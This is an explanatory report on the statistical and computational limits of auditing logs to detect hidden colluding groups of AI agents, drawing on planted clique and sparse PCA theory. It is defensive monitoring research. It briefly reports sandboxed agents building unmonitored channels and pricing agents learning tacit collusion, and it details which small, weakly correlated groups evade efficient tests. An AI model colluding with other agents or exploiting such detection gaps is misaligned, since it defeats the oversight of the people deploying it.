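# Detecting coordinated behaviour among AI agents: when efficient statistical tests can and cannot find a hidden correlated group

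## What an audit for coordination among AI agents tests

Detecting coordinated behaviour among AI agents means deciding, from records of what many agents did, whether some of them acted together. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that acts with little supervision, for example by sending messages, placing bids, writing code or calling other software. AI safety researchers have written a good deal about why agents might collude and how their owners could discourage it. Separately, and mostly without AI agents in mind, statisticians and theoretical computer scientists have worked out how strong a pattern in a large table of numbers must be for any procedure to find it, and how much stronger it must be for a reasonably fast procedure to find it.

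Both bodies of work bear on the problem of an auditor who has records of several thousand agents and suspects that a few dozen of them act together, but doesn't know which. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends that platforms keep the records such an auditor would want: messages between agents with their timestamps, actions such as bids, prices and tool calls, and reads and writes to shared memory. Each agent's records may look ordinary on their own, with perhaps a price slightly above the average, but thirty prices that rise and fall in the same hours might reveal coordination.

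### A hypothesis test with an unknown group

The statistical theory uses much less information than a transcript contains. The auditor records only one number for each agent in each round, such as the price the agent set that hour. With n agents and m rounds, these numbers form an n × m table called the agent log. The hidden group has k members, and the pairwise correlation ρ (rho) measures how closely any two members' numbers move together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect positive linear relation.

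Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) cite a security incident from that year in which sandboxed agents built unmonitored channels to one another. Their paper, *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that no agents collude or that at least one unknown subgroup does. The null model describes the log if no agents collude. The planted model describes the log if some do, as though a correlated group had been planted at an unknown place in an innocent log. The auditor can flag an innocent log (a false alarm, or type-I error) or pass a log that contains a group (a miss, or type-II error).

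*Detecting positive correlations in a multivariate sample* (Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2015) provides the model behind most of the mathematics. The paper is about variables in a sample. Treating each variable as an agent is an inference, and no published work appears to apply the paper's thresholds to audits of AI agents. Under the null model, every entry of the table is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The planted model is the same except that some k of the n columns have correlation at least ρ with each other, and these can be any k columns. Rounds are independent in both models. A test's risk is the probability of a false alarm plus the worst-case probability of a miss. A test that always raises the alarm has risk 1, so a useful test must have lower risk. Detection counts as reliable when the risk goes to 0 as the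 log grows.

Coordination is hard to detect when the auditor doesn't know which agents to check. Suppose 30 of 1,000 agents form a hidden group with pairwise correlation ρ = 0.04, and the audit covers 100 rounds. If the auditor knew the 30 names, they could add up those agents' numbers in each round. The total would have variance 30 for unconnected agents, but 30 + 30 × 29 × 0.04, or about 65, for the group. Over 100 rounds, a doubling of the variance is very easy to see. This test doesn't use the other 970 agents' numbers. *Detection of Correlations* (Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2012) proves a version of this result for a single round. When the auditor knows which group to check, detection depends only on the product ρk, where k is the group's size, and not on the total number of agents n.

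Without the informant, an auditor has about 10^57 groups of 30 to consider, and some of them will look coordinated by chance. Checking pairs doesn't help with these numbers either, because several unconnected pairs among the 499,500 should reach a sample correlation of 0.4 by chance, ten times the true correlation inside the group.

Arias-Castro and colleagues show that when the number of rounds, m, is small compared with log n, reliable detection needs either a correlation close to 1 or a group much larger than √n. Once m reaches a large enough multiple of log n, even a group of two can be detected, and the correlation needed to detect it shrinks slowly towards zero.

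If the planted model names one particular group and one particular correlation, the best test follows from a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It computes how much more probable the log is under the planted model than under the null model, and raises the alarm when this ratio is large. For an unknown group, Rose and colleagues report that nobody has found a test that is best in every case. They think it likely that none exists, because the best choice would depend on how many agents collude and how strongly. An auditor who fixes k and ρ and treats every group as equally likely can get an optimal test for the average risk by averaging the ratio over all possible groups, but that average has 10^57 terms in the example above. The scan test has the same problem, because it examines every candidate group to find the most correlated one.

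Detection means deciding whether a coordinated group exists. Identifying its members is a separate task, called recovery, which an auditor needs in order to suspend any of them. The two tasks can differ in difficulty. In *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, Wein (2025) gives the example of a network with an unusually dense patch hidden in it. In some regimes, the total number of links reveals that the patch exists, but no known fast method can locate it.

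### The shared signal

A group in which every pair has the same correlation ρ has a simple description, which Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi take from a lemma of Berman's. For a member i of the group in round t,

X(t, i) = √ρ · V(t) + √(1 − ρ) · Y(t, i)

where V(t) is one random number that the whole group shares in that round and Y(t, i) is private noise, fresh for each agent. All the V's and Y's are independent standard normal variables. The weights keep everything in proportion: the variance of each record is ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1, as before, and two members have only V in common, which gives them covariance ρ. With ρ = 0.04 each record is 0.2 times the shared signal plus about 0.98 times private noise.

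Under this model, each agent's own record has the same distribution whether or not the agent belongs to the group, so inspecting agents one at a time can do no better than guessing. The shared signal also pushes the group up in some rounds and down in others, so averaging an agent's record over time cancels the signal. A test therefore has to use products of different agents' records, which for agents in the group are positive on average whichever way the signal points.

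Assuming that every pair in the group has the same correlation ρ is restrictive, as noted in the 2012 paper, but the paper's tests also work when the correlations differ, as long as each is at least ρ.

A more serious limitation is that the test may not reveal what V is. V might be a plan the agents agreed on, the market price of copper, or a quirk of the language model they all run on. If an agreed plan and an innocent signal have the same distribution, the logs they produce do too, and no test on the table alone can tell them apart, however long it runs. A significant result supports the conclusion that some agents share a signal, but deciding whether that signal is innocent requires other evidence.

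### Correlation, coordination and collusion

Agents' actions can be correlated without being coordinated. Suppose fifty purchasing agents cut their bids for copper within an hour of the news that a mine has reopened, and none has seen another's bid. Their bids are correlated because the news is a common cause, which is a shared influence that makes agents act alike without responding to one another.

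Suppose ten coding agents divide a job through a shared task list, so that they start and pause together. This is coordination, meaning dependence that arises because agents respond to one another or follow a shared plan. Their owner set up the list for this purpose and expects them to use it.

Collusion is coordination against the aims of the people who deployed the agents. If a firm has twenty agents bid against each other for its delivery contracts, and the agents learn to take turns winning with a high bid, they are colluding, even if they never exchange messages. Economists distinguish explicit collusion, which involves meetings or written agreements, from tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match each other's moves.

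*The AI risk repository* (2024) defines collusion as undesired cooperation between AI agents. It separates this from miscoordination, where agents with the same goals fail to cooperate, and conflict, where agents with different goals compete harmfully. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the same three categories. The definition doesn't specify who must find the cooperation undesirable. Idowu and colleagues describe simulated pricing agents, from work by Calvano and others, that learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating or being instructed to collude. A seller who deployed such an agent might welcome the higher price, but customers and a market regulator would object. An auditor therefore has to decide whose aims count before treating the log as evidence of collusion, because a correlation coefficient can't determine that.

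### The planted clique and the gap

Computer scientists draw the line between feasible and infeasible tests at polynomial time. A test runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the log. Comparing all pairs of agents qualifies, since doubling the number of agents, n, roughly quadruples the work. Checking all 10^57 candidate groups of 30 also formally qualifies, because the running time grows like the thirtieth power of n. A polynomial-time test can therefore still be infeasible in practice. If the group size grows with n, checking every group no longer takes polynomial time.

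The planted clique problem is the standard example of a problem that is solvable in principle but apparently infeasible in practice. Someone builds a graph on n points, called vertices, by tossing a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to join them with an edge. They may then secretly choose k vertices and join every pair among them, forming a clique. The problem is to determine from the finished graph alone whether they planted a clique.

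A random graph on n vertices contains cliques by chance, and the largest has about 2 log₂ n vertices. If a planted clique is noticeably larger than this, checking every set of its size will reveal it. In a graph with a million vertices, the largest chance clique has about 40 vertices, and there are around 10^192 sets of 40 to check. All known polynomial-time methods need a clique of order √n, or about 1,000 vertices in this case.

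The square root appears even in the simplest test, which counts edges. A planted clique of size k adds about k²/4 edges, because about half of its k²/2 pairs would be connected by chance anyway. The total number of edges in a purely random graph has a standard deviation of about 0.35n. The added edges stand out once k² is well above n, which means k is a few times √n.

Better polynomial-time algorithms have lowered the multiple of √n at which a clique can be found, but not the √n scaling itself. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reports that an algorithm published by Deshpande and Montanari in 2015 finds cliques down to about 0.61√n in time nearly proportional to the size of the graph. The paper also introduces a method that reaches 0.33√n in about the time it takes to multiply two n × n matrices. Algorithms can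 reach any fixed fraction of √n, but smaller fractions require running times that grow as higher powers of n. Despite decades of trying, nobody has found a polynomial-time method for cliques that are vanishingly small compared with √n, and the planted clique conjecture holds that none exists.

An audit resembles the hidden clique problem. The agents are the vertices of a graph, and two agents are joined when the products of their records have a positive sum over the rounds. Unconnected agents are joined half the time, as with the coin, and a group with a strong enough shared signal becomes a clique. But the edges of this graph depend on one another, because if A moves with B and B moves with C, then A tends to move with C. This has a drastic effect in short logs. When the number of rounds m is a small multiple of log n, the graph contains accidental cliques of size n^a for almost any a below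 1. When m is at least 9 log² n, the largest has size at most of order log³ n. Arias-Castro and colleagues, who discuss the same graph in geometric terms, believed that the scan test poses a fundamentally hard computational problem, similar in spirit to the hidden clique, but said they had no rigorous argument for this.

The two clique sizes correspond to two thresholds for correlation. The statistical threshold is the weakest correlation that any test can detect, however long it runs. The computational threshold is the weakest that a known or conjectured polynomial-time test can detect. The range between them is the statistical-computational gap, where the log contains enough evidence to detect the correlation but no known efficient test can do so.

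Views differ on what an auditor should make of the gap. Some hold that efficient tests have a hard limit. *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013) assumes that planted clique is hard and derives limits on every polynomial-time test for a related correlation problem. Wein surveys further support from the failure of low-degree polynomials, a broad family of efficient tests. Others consider the evidence for that limit weak, and even Wein, who finds the low-degree framework useful, implores readers not to be overconfident about its conjectures. A third group expects the independence assumption to fail long before computing time runs out, because shared training data, similar architectures and a common environment can all make agents look coordinated when they are not. Idowu and colleagues call telling coordination from correlation the fundamental challenge in AI monitoring. Still others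 would have the auditor look at different evidence, such as the conversation logs and measures of regret (how far a joint decision falls short of the best available one) in the auditing framework *Colosseum* (2026), or the models' internal activations, which Rose and colleagues probe.

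## The efficient tests and the correlation each can detect

The width of the gap depends on what each test can detect. Three simple tests run in polynomial time: one adds up all the agents, one looks for the most correlated pair, and one looks for the weighted combination of agents that varies most. The scan test, which does not run in polynomial time when the group size k grows with n, gives an idea of what an auditor could gain from unlimited computing.

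All four tests work from the same quantities. For any two agents, multiply their numbers in each round and average the products over the m rounds. This average is the pair's sample covariance. For unconnected agents it scatters around 0 with standard deviation 1/√m, and for two members of the group it scatters around ρ. The running example is an audit of n = 10,000 agents over m = 1,000 rounds, which gives about 50 million pairs and a scatter of 0.032. (As before, applying the formulas to agents is an inference. All logarithms are natural.)

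### Adding up all the agents

The sum test adds all n numbers in each round, squares the total, and adds the squares over the rounds. If the agents are independent, each round's total has variance n. A hidden group of k agents contains k(k − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair adds ρ to the variance, so it rises to n + ρk(k − 1).

An auditor's estimate of this variance from m rounds has a relative error of about √(2/m). The test can therefore detect the group when ρk(k − 1)/n is a few times √(2/m), which means that ρ must be of order n/(k²√m). Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that the test becomes reliable if ρk²√m/n grows without limit, and that it is powerless at any cut-off if that quantity shrinks to zero.

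In the example, the relative error is 4.5%, so a cut-off at three standard deviations lies 13.4% above the expected variance of 10,000. A group of 500 reaches the cut-off at ρ = 0.0054, because its 249,500 ordered pairs then add about 1,340 to the variance. A group of ten has only 90 ordered pairs, so even perfectly correlated members would raise the variance by less than 1%, and the test would miss them.

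The test also relies on the members moving in the same direction. Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel (2018), in *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure*, point out that it fails if positive and negative members balance exactly, but that a 51% majority on one side is enough. This is true as the log grows without limit, but it would help little in a real audit, because a 51–49 split shrinks the group's contribution to the total by a factor of 2,500.

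### The largest pair

For a small group it makes more sense to compute every pair's sample correlation and look at the largest. The cut-off has to be higher than anything 50 million innocent pairs are likely to produce. The chance that one such pair exceeds r is roughly e^(−mr²/2), and there are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number above r falls below one at about

r = 2√(log n / m).

In the example this is 0.19. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices*, prove that the largest correlation among independent variables approaches this value. They also show that, if L is the largest correlation in absolute value, the probability that mL² − 4 log n + log log n falls below y approaches exp(−e^(−y/2)/√(8π)). Under this law, the largest chance correlation in the example has a median of 0.18. A cut-off of 0.193 gives false alarms in 5% of audits, and a cut-off of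 0.201 gives them in 1%. The records need not follow a bell curve. If they are bounded, as bids under a price cap are, the largest correlation approaches the same value as long as log n is small compared with m.

The formula doesn't contain k because the test uses only one pair, so it slightly overstates the correlation needed for detection. A group of ten has 45 pairs, and the highest sample correlation among them will typically exceed ρ by almost 0.07, so the test should detect about half of such groups at ρ = 0.13.

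Computing 50 million correlations over 1,000 rounds takes about 50 billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do quickly. For much larger populations, *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) builds on a method that finds strongly correlated pairs without checking every pair, provided that the strong correlations are well above the weak ones.

### The top eigenvalue

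The eigenvalue test finds the weighted sum of the agents' numbers that varies most from round to round. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights could increase the variance. The largest variance that such a sum can have in the log is the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix, the n × n table of all sample covariances. Standard software computes this eigenvalue quickly, without trying every choice of weights.

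With unlimited rounds, this test would work very well, because every weighted sum of independent agents has variance 1, whereas equal weights on the k members give variance 1 + θ, where θ = ρ(k − 1). But in a finite log, the weights can also fit the noise. *Optimal Detection of Sparse Principal Components in High Dimension* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2013) reviews the classical results, which show that for independent records the top eigenvalue settles near (1 + √(n/m))². In the example this is 17.3, although the true value is 1.

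A strong enough group produces an eigenvalue of its own, near

1 + θ + n/m + (n/m)/θ.

This expression is smallest at θ = √(n/m), where it equals (1 + √(n/m))², the value that noise produces. The group's eigenvalue separates from the rest only when θ is above √(n/m); below that, the top eigenvalue looks the same as it would without a group. The threshold is therefore ρ = √(n/m)/(k − 1), or about √(n/m)/k. In the example, √(n/m) is 3.16, so a group of ten needs ρ = 0.35 and a group of 50 needs 0.065.

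Weights can be negative, so this test works even when members move in opposite directions. It is harder to use when agents have different variances, as real agents surely do. Cai and Jiang consider a null model with all variances equal to 1 too restrictive for many applications, and say that eigenvalue tests are hard to adapt to the weaker hypothesis of independence alone. The pair test avoids this problem because a correlation coefficient already divides out each agent's variance.

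### Scanning every group

The scan test applies the sum test to each candidate group instead of the whole population. For a group of k agents, it adds their numbers in each round and estimates the variance of the total from the m rounds. If the agents are independent, the true variance is k, and the chance that the estimate exceeds k(1 + 2√(x/m) + 2x/m) is at most e^(−x) for any positive x.

There are N = n!/(k!(n − k)!) groups to check. If x is slightly larger than log N, then N times e^(−x) is less than one, and probably no innocent group crosses the cut-off. The hidden group's own variance is k(1 + ρ(k − 1)), so it crosses when ρ reaches about

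[2√(x/m) + 2x/m] / (k − 1), with x = log N.

For k = 10 there are about 3 × 10³³ groups, so x is 77 and the threshold is 0.079. For k = 50, x is 312 and the threshold is 0.036. These thresholds are overestimates. The sharper tail bound that Arias-Castro and colleagues use lowers them to 0.074 and 0.032.

Berthet and Rigollet analyse a close relative of the scan, which also chooses the best weights within each group, and show that computing it for an arbitrary matrix is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for it could also find cliques in arbitrary graphs. This is a worst-case result, so the random matrices that an audit produces may still be easier. They also propose an efficient substitute. Its simplest version sets all small covariances to zero, computes the top eigenvalue of what remains, and adds a penalty for the amount it removed. It needs a signal stronger than the scan's by a factor of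 about √k, which is roughly what the pair test needs.

### The four tests in the example

| Group size k | Sum test | Largest pair | Top eigenvalue | Scan test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | cannot detect | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.079 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.065 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| 500 | 0.0054 | 0.19 | 0.0063 | 0.014 |

The table gives the smallest correlation ρ that each test can detect with 10,000 agents and 1,000 rounds. For the sum and scan tests, this is the ρ at which the group's expected score just reaches the cut-off. At that ρ, a test detects about half the groups, and detecting nearly all of them requires a somewhat higher ρ.

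For ten agents, the pair test is the best of the three efficient tests, but only the scan can detect correlations between 0.079 and 0.19. For 50 agents, the eigenvalue test is the best of the three, and the range that only the scan can detect narrows to 0.036–0.065. For 500 agents, no such range exists, because the sum test can detect a correlation less than half as strong as the weakest one the scan can detect.

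The sum test can outperform the exhaustive scan because the scan makes about 10⁸⁶⁰ comparisons when k = 500, and its cut-off must be high enough that none of them raises a false alarm, while the sum test makes only one comparison. An auditor with unlimited time would run both tests.

### Why the change comes near √n

The following estimates omit constants and logarithms. The pair test compares ρ with the noise in one sample covariance, which is 1/√m. The sum test adds up about n² sample covariances. Their errors mostly cancel, leaving noise of about n/√m, while the group contributes k²ρ. The sum test is therefore better than the pair test when k² is larger than n. For the same reason, counting edges reveals a planted clique only once it has around √n members.

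At k = √n, the eigenvalue test needs a correlation of √(n/m)/k = 1/√m, the same as the other two efficient tests. At the same k, the scan needs only about 1/√(km), if the log is long enough.

In practice, constant factors move the crossovers away from √n. With 10,000 agents, √n is 100, but the eigenvalue test overtakes the pair test at k ≈ 18, and the sum test overtakes the eigenvalue test only at k ≈ 424.

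In every problem Brennan and colleagues study, the best algorithm changes at √n. Their main example, with about as many rounds as variables, is sparse principal component analysis, the search for a few variables that share a direction of high variance. Their signal strength corresponds to θ here, although in their model the members' individual variances also rise a little. If most members move in the same direction, the gap closes near k = n^(2/3), where the sum test's n/(k²√m) equals the scan's 1/√(km). For 10,000 agents, n^(2/3) is 464, but with the constants in the example the two tests' thresholds are equal at about 280.

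If the members' directions balance, the sum test doesn't work and the gap doesn't close at n^(2/3). Wein reports that, when the signal is below the eigenvalue threshold, the best known running times for this version grow roughly like exp(k²/n). This is manageable for k up to about √n, beyond which there is a gradual trade-off between signal strength and running time.

Even when the sum test can detect a weaker correlation than the eigenvalue test, it doesn't identify the group's members. Brennan and colleagues show that, if a conjecture about recovering dense patches in networks is true, efficient methods for identifying the members of a group larger than √n can at best match the eigenvalue test. For the group of 500 this makes little difference, since the sum test's threshold is 0.0054 and the eigenvalue test's is 0.0063. The difference matters more for larger groups, because the sum test's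 threshold falls like 1/k² with group size k, while the eigenvalue test's falls like 1/k.

### What no test can beat

To rule out a test that does better than the scan, Arias-Castro and colleagues consider the optimal test for a group placed at random, which uses the likelihood ratio averaged over all possible groups. If this average hardly varies when there is no group, no test can work well.

How much it varies depends on Z, the number of agents that two randomly chosen groups of size k have in common. On average Z is k²/n, so two random groups much smaller than √n usually share no agents. An overlap of Z agents contributes a term of at most about cosh(3ρZ)^m to the variation. The bound uses the hyperbolic cosine, cosh, because the group's shared signal is equally likely to be positive or negative in each round. For small u, cosh u is about 1 + u²/2, so weak correlations contribute in proportion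 to ρ² rather than ρ. The authors' earlier method used an exponential instead of cosh and gave a bound too loose to be useful for most logs with many rounds.

The results fall into three regimes:

- For groups well below √n in a long log, where m is much larger than k log n, no test works if ρ is far below √(log n/(mk)). The scan test works above that level.
- For groups well below √n in a shorter log, where m is much smaller than k log n, the limit is about log n/m (or a constant, if that is smaller). The scan test again comes close to it.
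- For groups well above √n, the sum test's n/(k²√m) is the limit if k is also well above n^(2/3), or if the log is short enough. Otherwise the scan test is again close to the best possible.

As a rule of thumb, the local test (the scan) beats the global test (the sum) when k^(3/2)/n and k²/(n√m) are both small. In the example, the larger of the two is 0.003 for ten agents, 0.035 for 50 and 1.1 for 500, which agrees with the table.

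"Close" here means up to constant and sometimes logarithmic factors, which can matter a lot in an actual audit. With the example's numbers and k = 10, the lower bound implies that every test has a risk of at least 0.85 at ρ = 0.013, while the scan starts to work at about ρ = 0.079. These theorems don't establish whether any test works between those two values, which differ by a factor of six.

The paper also seems too generous in saying that Berthet and Rigollet's efficient substitute matches the scan whenever m is small compared with k log n. By the paper's own formulas, the substitute needs a correlation of √(log n/m) and the scan needs log n/m, and these agree only when m is as small as log n. In the example, leaving out constants, the first is 0.096 and the second is 0.009.

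### One round and many

In their earlier paper, Arias-Castro and colleagues studied the case where the auditor sees only one round. The sum test then works if ρk²/n is large, so it can find groups much larger than √n. Groups much smaller than √n can be detected only if their members are almost perfectly correlated.

Under the shared-signal formula, the k members' numbers in one round cluster around a common value, within a width of about √(1 − ρ). A window of that width, w, also contains about nw unconnected agents, give or take √(nw). The cluster stands out only if k is larger than √(nw), so √(1 − ρ) has to be below about k²/n. For ten members among 10,000 agents, 1 − ρ can be at most about 0.0001. A histogram test that looks for an overfull bin comes close to this limit.

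Searching through the groups does badly with one round. The generalized likelihood ratio test does this by picking the group that best fits the planted model. If ρ is below 0.6 and k is small compared with n^0.7, the test's risk doesn't go to zero, even in cases where the sum test finds the group easily.

A few more rounds don't change much. Arias-Castro and colleagues found that the turning point comes when m reaches a multiple of log n, and the pair test can then find a group of two. Two unconnected agents may easily post similar numbers in one round, but they are unlikely to keep doing so, and the number of rounds needed to rule out coincidence among all n²/2 pairs grows only with log n. The pair test's formula, 2√(log n/m), drops below 1 at m = 4 log n, which is 37 rounds for 10,000 agents. Finding a pair with ρ = 0.5 takes about 150 rounds.

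Around this turning point, an efficient test comes within a constant factor of the best possible for groups well below √n. It searches over sets of rounds rather than sets of agents. For each set of ℓ rounds, it adds up each agent's numbers in those rounds, then sums the k largest totals. If the set contains rounds in which the shared signal was high, the group's members rank near the top together. With 13 rounds there are only 8,192 sets to try, fewer than there are agents, and the whole test takes time of order n² log n. With 1,000 rounds there are far too many sets to search. For logs of that length, the paper uses weaker tests, such as the largest pair, and leaves open how much better a polynomial-time test could be.

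## The case that small, weakly correlated groups escape every efficient test

In the running example, the scan test can detect a group of ten with correlation 0.1, but the three efficient tests usually can't. Two arguments suggest that no other efficient test would do better. One that did would also solve the planted clique problem, and low-degree polynomials, a large family of efficient tests, fail in the same range.

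Neither argument is an unconditional proof. Wein explains that proving outright that no polynomial-time test exists would settle P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Even if P and NP differ, nobody knows how to use that to prove that problems with random data are hard. In November 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. P versus NP itself remained open, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Four days later, Basu and Sabin (2026) still described it as a problem AI might solve, in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*.

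### Turning a clique into a correlated group

Berthet and Rigollet's *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* gives a recipe for turning a graph into a table of data, so that a clique in the graph becomes a correlated group in the table. (Reading the paper's variables and samples as agents and rounds is again an inference.) For a graph with N vertices and a possible clique of size κ (kappa), the recipe is as follows:

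1. Pick m vertices at random to be the rounds, and about N/2 of the others to be agents.
2. For each agent and round, write +1 if the graph has an edge between the two vertices and −1 if it doesn't. Ignore all other edges.
3. Add agents whose entries are coin tosses until there are n agents, then shuffle the order of agents and rounds.
4. Toss a coin for each round, and on tails flip the sign of every entry in that round.

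Without a clique, every entry of the table is an independent coin toss. With a clique, some of its vertices have become agents and others rounds. Every clique agent has an edge to every clique round, so the clique agents' entries agree in those rounds, and the coin in step 4 determines whether they are all +1 or all −1. In the other rounds, their entries are independent. The correlation between two clique agents is therefore the share of rounds that came from the clique, about κ/N.

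Anyone with a fast test for such groups could detect cliques by building the table and running the test on it. So if no polynomial-time method can detect cliques much smaller than √N, no polynomial-time test can detect these groups when ρ is much smaller than 1/√N. In the most direct version of the proof, N is a fixed multiple of m, so the limit on ρ is of order 1/√m.

The largest-pair test needs a correlation of 2√(log n/m). For groups well below √n, no efficient test can do better, apart from the constant and the logarithm. The scan test needs only about √(log n/(mk)), which is lower by a factor of √k. The paper identifies this factor as the loss from requiring a computationally efficient test. The constant is large, however. If the test may err 5% of the time, the proof uses at least 1,600 vertices for each round, so it shows hardness only for correlations up to about 1/(40√m).

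The recipe also produces unusual data. The entries are ±1 rather than draws from a bell curve. The agents move in lockstep in a few rounds and independently in the rest, whereas the shared-signal model has a weak correlation in every round. The group can have more than k members. The theorem therefore covers only tests guaranteed to work across a whole class of distributions, including those that generate these tables. A test that works only on bell-curve data could still beat the limit. The proof requires fewer rounds than agents, which the paper calls an artifact of the reduction.

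### Bell-curve data and weaker assumptions

*Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) removes the first of these limitations. Its target is the spiked covariance model, the standard model of sparse principal component analysis. Each round is a draw from a multivariate normal distribution with extra variance θ in one direction that involves only k agents. This is almost the correlated-group model with θ ≈ kρ, except that members' variances rise slightly and some members may move opposite to the others.

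Earlier reductions to this model left a gap, for most group sizes, between what they proved hard and what the best known algorithms can solve. Brennan and Bresler trace this gap to the step that turns rows of the graph's table directly into rounds. A clique gives the table structure along both its rows and its columns, since the same few vertices matter in each. The conversion throws away half of that structure, because the rounds of a log are independent and the log has structure only along the agents.

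They instead turn the graph into a sample covariance matrix, whose rows and columns both represent agents, and then generate a log with that sample covariance. This reverses the comparison between audits and cliques from the start of the report. The obstacle is again that the entries of a covariance matrix depend on one another, unlike the edges of a random graph. Much of the proof shows that, with enough rounds, this dependence is too weak to notice.

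The new reduction also needs a weaker assumption. If someone found a fast algorithm for cliques of size N^0.4, leaving only smaller cliques hard, the older reductions would no longer reach the level of the best known tests at any group size. If the algorithm worked down to N^(1/3), they wouldn't show any gap. Brennan and Bresler prove that if cliques are hard up to size N^a, for any a between 0 and 1/2, then detecting a group is hard up to θ of about k/√m, or ρ of about 1/√m, ignoring logarithms. A modest improvement on the known tests for very small groups would therefore imply fast algorithms for cliques smaller than any fixed power of N, which would completely overturn the planted clique conjecture.

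This holds only for very small groups, with fewer than n^a agents and also fewer than m^(a/3). Even with a = 1/2, the second limit is m^(1/6), or about 3 agents for 1,000 rounds and 10 for a million. The result for larger groups requires the full conjecture, with a = 1/2. A second theorem then gives limits that match the best known algorithms at all group sizes, in a version of the model where the group's size and signal strength can vary a little. For groups well above √m agents and at most of order m, the limit is the level of the top-eigenvalue test.

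The conjecture still stood in September 2026. Kunisky and Mao list four families of methods that provably fail, or nearly fail, on cliques much smaller than √N: Metropolis dynamics (a standard random search), statistical query algorithms (which use only estimated averages of the data), low-degree polynomials, and the sum-of-squares hierarchy (a powerful family of convex optimisation methods). The known proofs for sum-of-squares don't quite reach √N.

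### Why low-degree polynomials

A reduction shows that one problem is at least as hard as another. The low-degree method studies a single problem directly, by determining which polynomials in the log's entries can distinguish the planted model from the null model. The sum test's score is a polynomial of degree 2, since it is a sum of products of two entries.

For a polynomial f, compare its average in the two models:

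(mean of f under the planted model − mean of f under the null model) / (standard deviation of f under the null model).

The low-degree advantage at degree D is the largest value of this ratio over all polynomials of degree at most D. If it stays bounded as the log grows, no such polynomial can separate the two models by many standard deviations. An unbounded advantage doesn't guarantee that one can, because the ratio doesn't account for how much f varies when a group is present. A few rare logs with enormous scores can raise the planted mean without helping the auditor with a typical log.

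The number of terms in a polynomial of fixed degree grows like a fixed power of the size of the log, so a computer can evaluate the polynomial in polynomial time. It is harder to determine whether every useful polynomial-time test has a low-degree substitute, and what degree should count as "low".

Wein uses the top eigenvalue to show why the required degree is about log n. Suppose a matrix built from the agents' log is scaled so that the noise eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and the group adds an eigenvalue of 1.1. The sum of the 2r-th powers of all the eigenvalues is a polynomial in the matrix's entries. Noise contributes at most n to this sum, and the group contributes 1.1^(2r), which exceeds n once r is greater than log n/(2 log 1.1). For 10,000 agents, that means r = 49. If the matrix's entries are covariances, each of degree 2, the polynomial has degree 196, or about 21 times log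 n, so the constant can be substantial even though the degree grows only like log n.

Many other good algorithms have substitutes of this kind, including some that count small patterns in networks and some that pass messages between neighbouring vertices. In 2018, Hopkins generalised this observation into a conjecture that no polynomial-time test works if the advantage stays bounded at some degree slightly above log n, such as (log n)^1.1, provided that the problem is symmetric and the data contain some noise. More generally, degree D should correspond to running times of roughly n^D.

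*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) have since reported constructed counterexamples to general versions of the rule, so its supporters now rely on it for problems that resemble those where it has worked. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves one simple case: if the data are a string of bits whose order carries no information, and polynomials of degree above log n gain almost no advantage over a uniformly random string, then no test of any kind can tell the two apart.

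### The calculation for a correlated group

When the log's entries are independent standard normal variables, products of distinct entries have mean 0 and variance 1, and different products are uncorrelated. The best polynomial weights each product by its mean under the planted model. The squared advantage is the sum of the squares of these means, so we can calculate it by counting the products and finding their means under that model. Products that repeat an entry need a small correction but follow the same pattern.

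Most of these means are zero. A product has a nonzero mean only if all its agents belong to the group and each round appears in it an even number of times, because the shared signal V(t) is as likely to be negative as positive.

The simplest useful product multiplies two agents' entries in the same round. Its mean is ρ if both agents are in the group, which happens with probability about k²/n², so its overall mean is ρk²/n². There are about mn²/2 such products, and their squared means add up to

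A = (mn²/2) × (ρk²/n²)² = mρ²k⁴/(2n²).

A reaches 1 when ρ = √2 · n/(k²√m), which is exactly the sum test's level, because √A is the number of standard deviations by which a group raises the sum test's score. For 500 agents at ρ = 0.0054, A is about 9, so the group raises the score by about three standard deviations, which was the cut-off in the example.

Now take the same two agents in two different rounds and multiply all four entries. The mean is ρ² if both agents are in the group, and the probability of that is still k²/n², because the second round involves no new agents. There are about m²n²/4 of these products, which gives

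B = (m²n²/4) × (ρ²k²/n²)² = m²ρ⁴k⁴/(4n²).

B reaches 1 at ρ = √2 · √(n/m)/k, which is √2 times the eigenvalue test's threshold. Longer products account for the factor √2. If d agents are arranged in a ring and each neighbouring pair has its own round, the product has 2d entries. With λ = ρk√(m/n), which equals 1 at the eigenvalue test's threshold, the rings of d agents together contribute λ^(2d)/(2d), which is B when d = 2.

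If λ is below 1, the contributions shrink as the rings get longer. At λ = 0.9, the contributions from all ring lengths total only 0.43. If λ is above 1, the contributions eventually grow without limit, but near the threshold this takes a polynomial of high degree. At λ = 1.1, the shortest ring length that contributes more than 1 is 20 agents, which requires a polynomial of degree 40.

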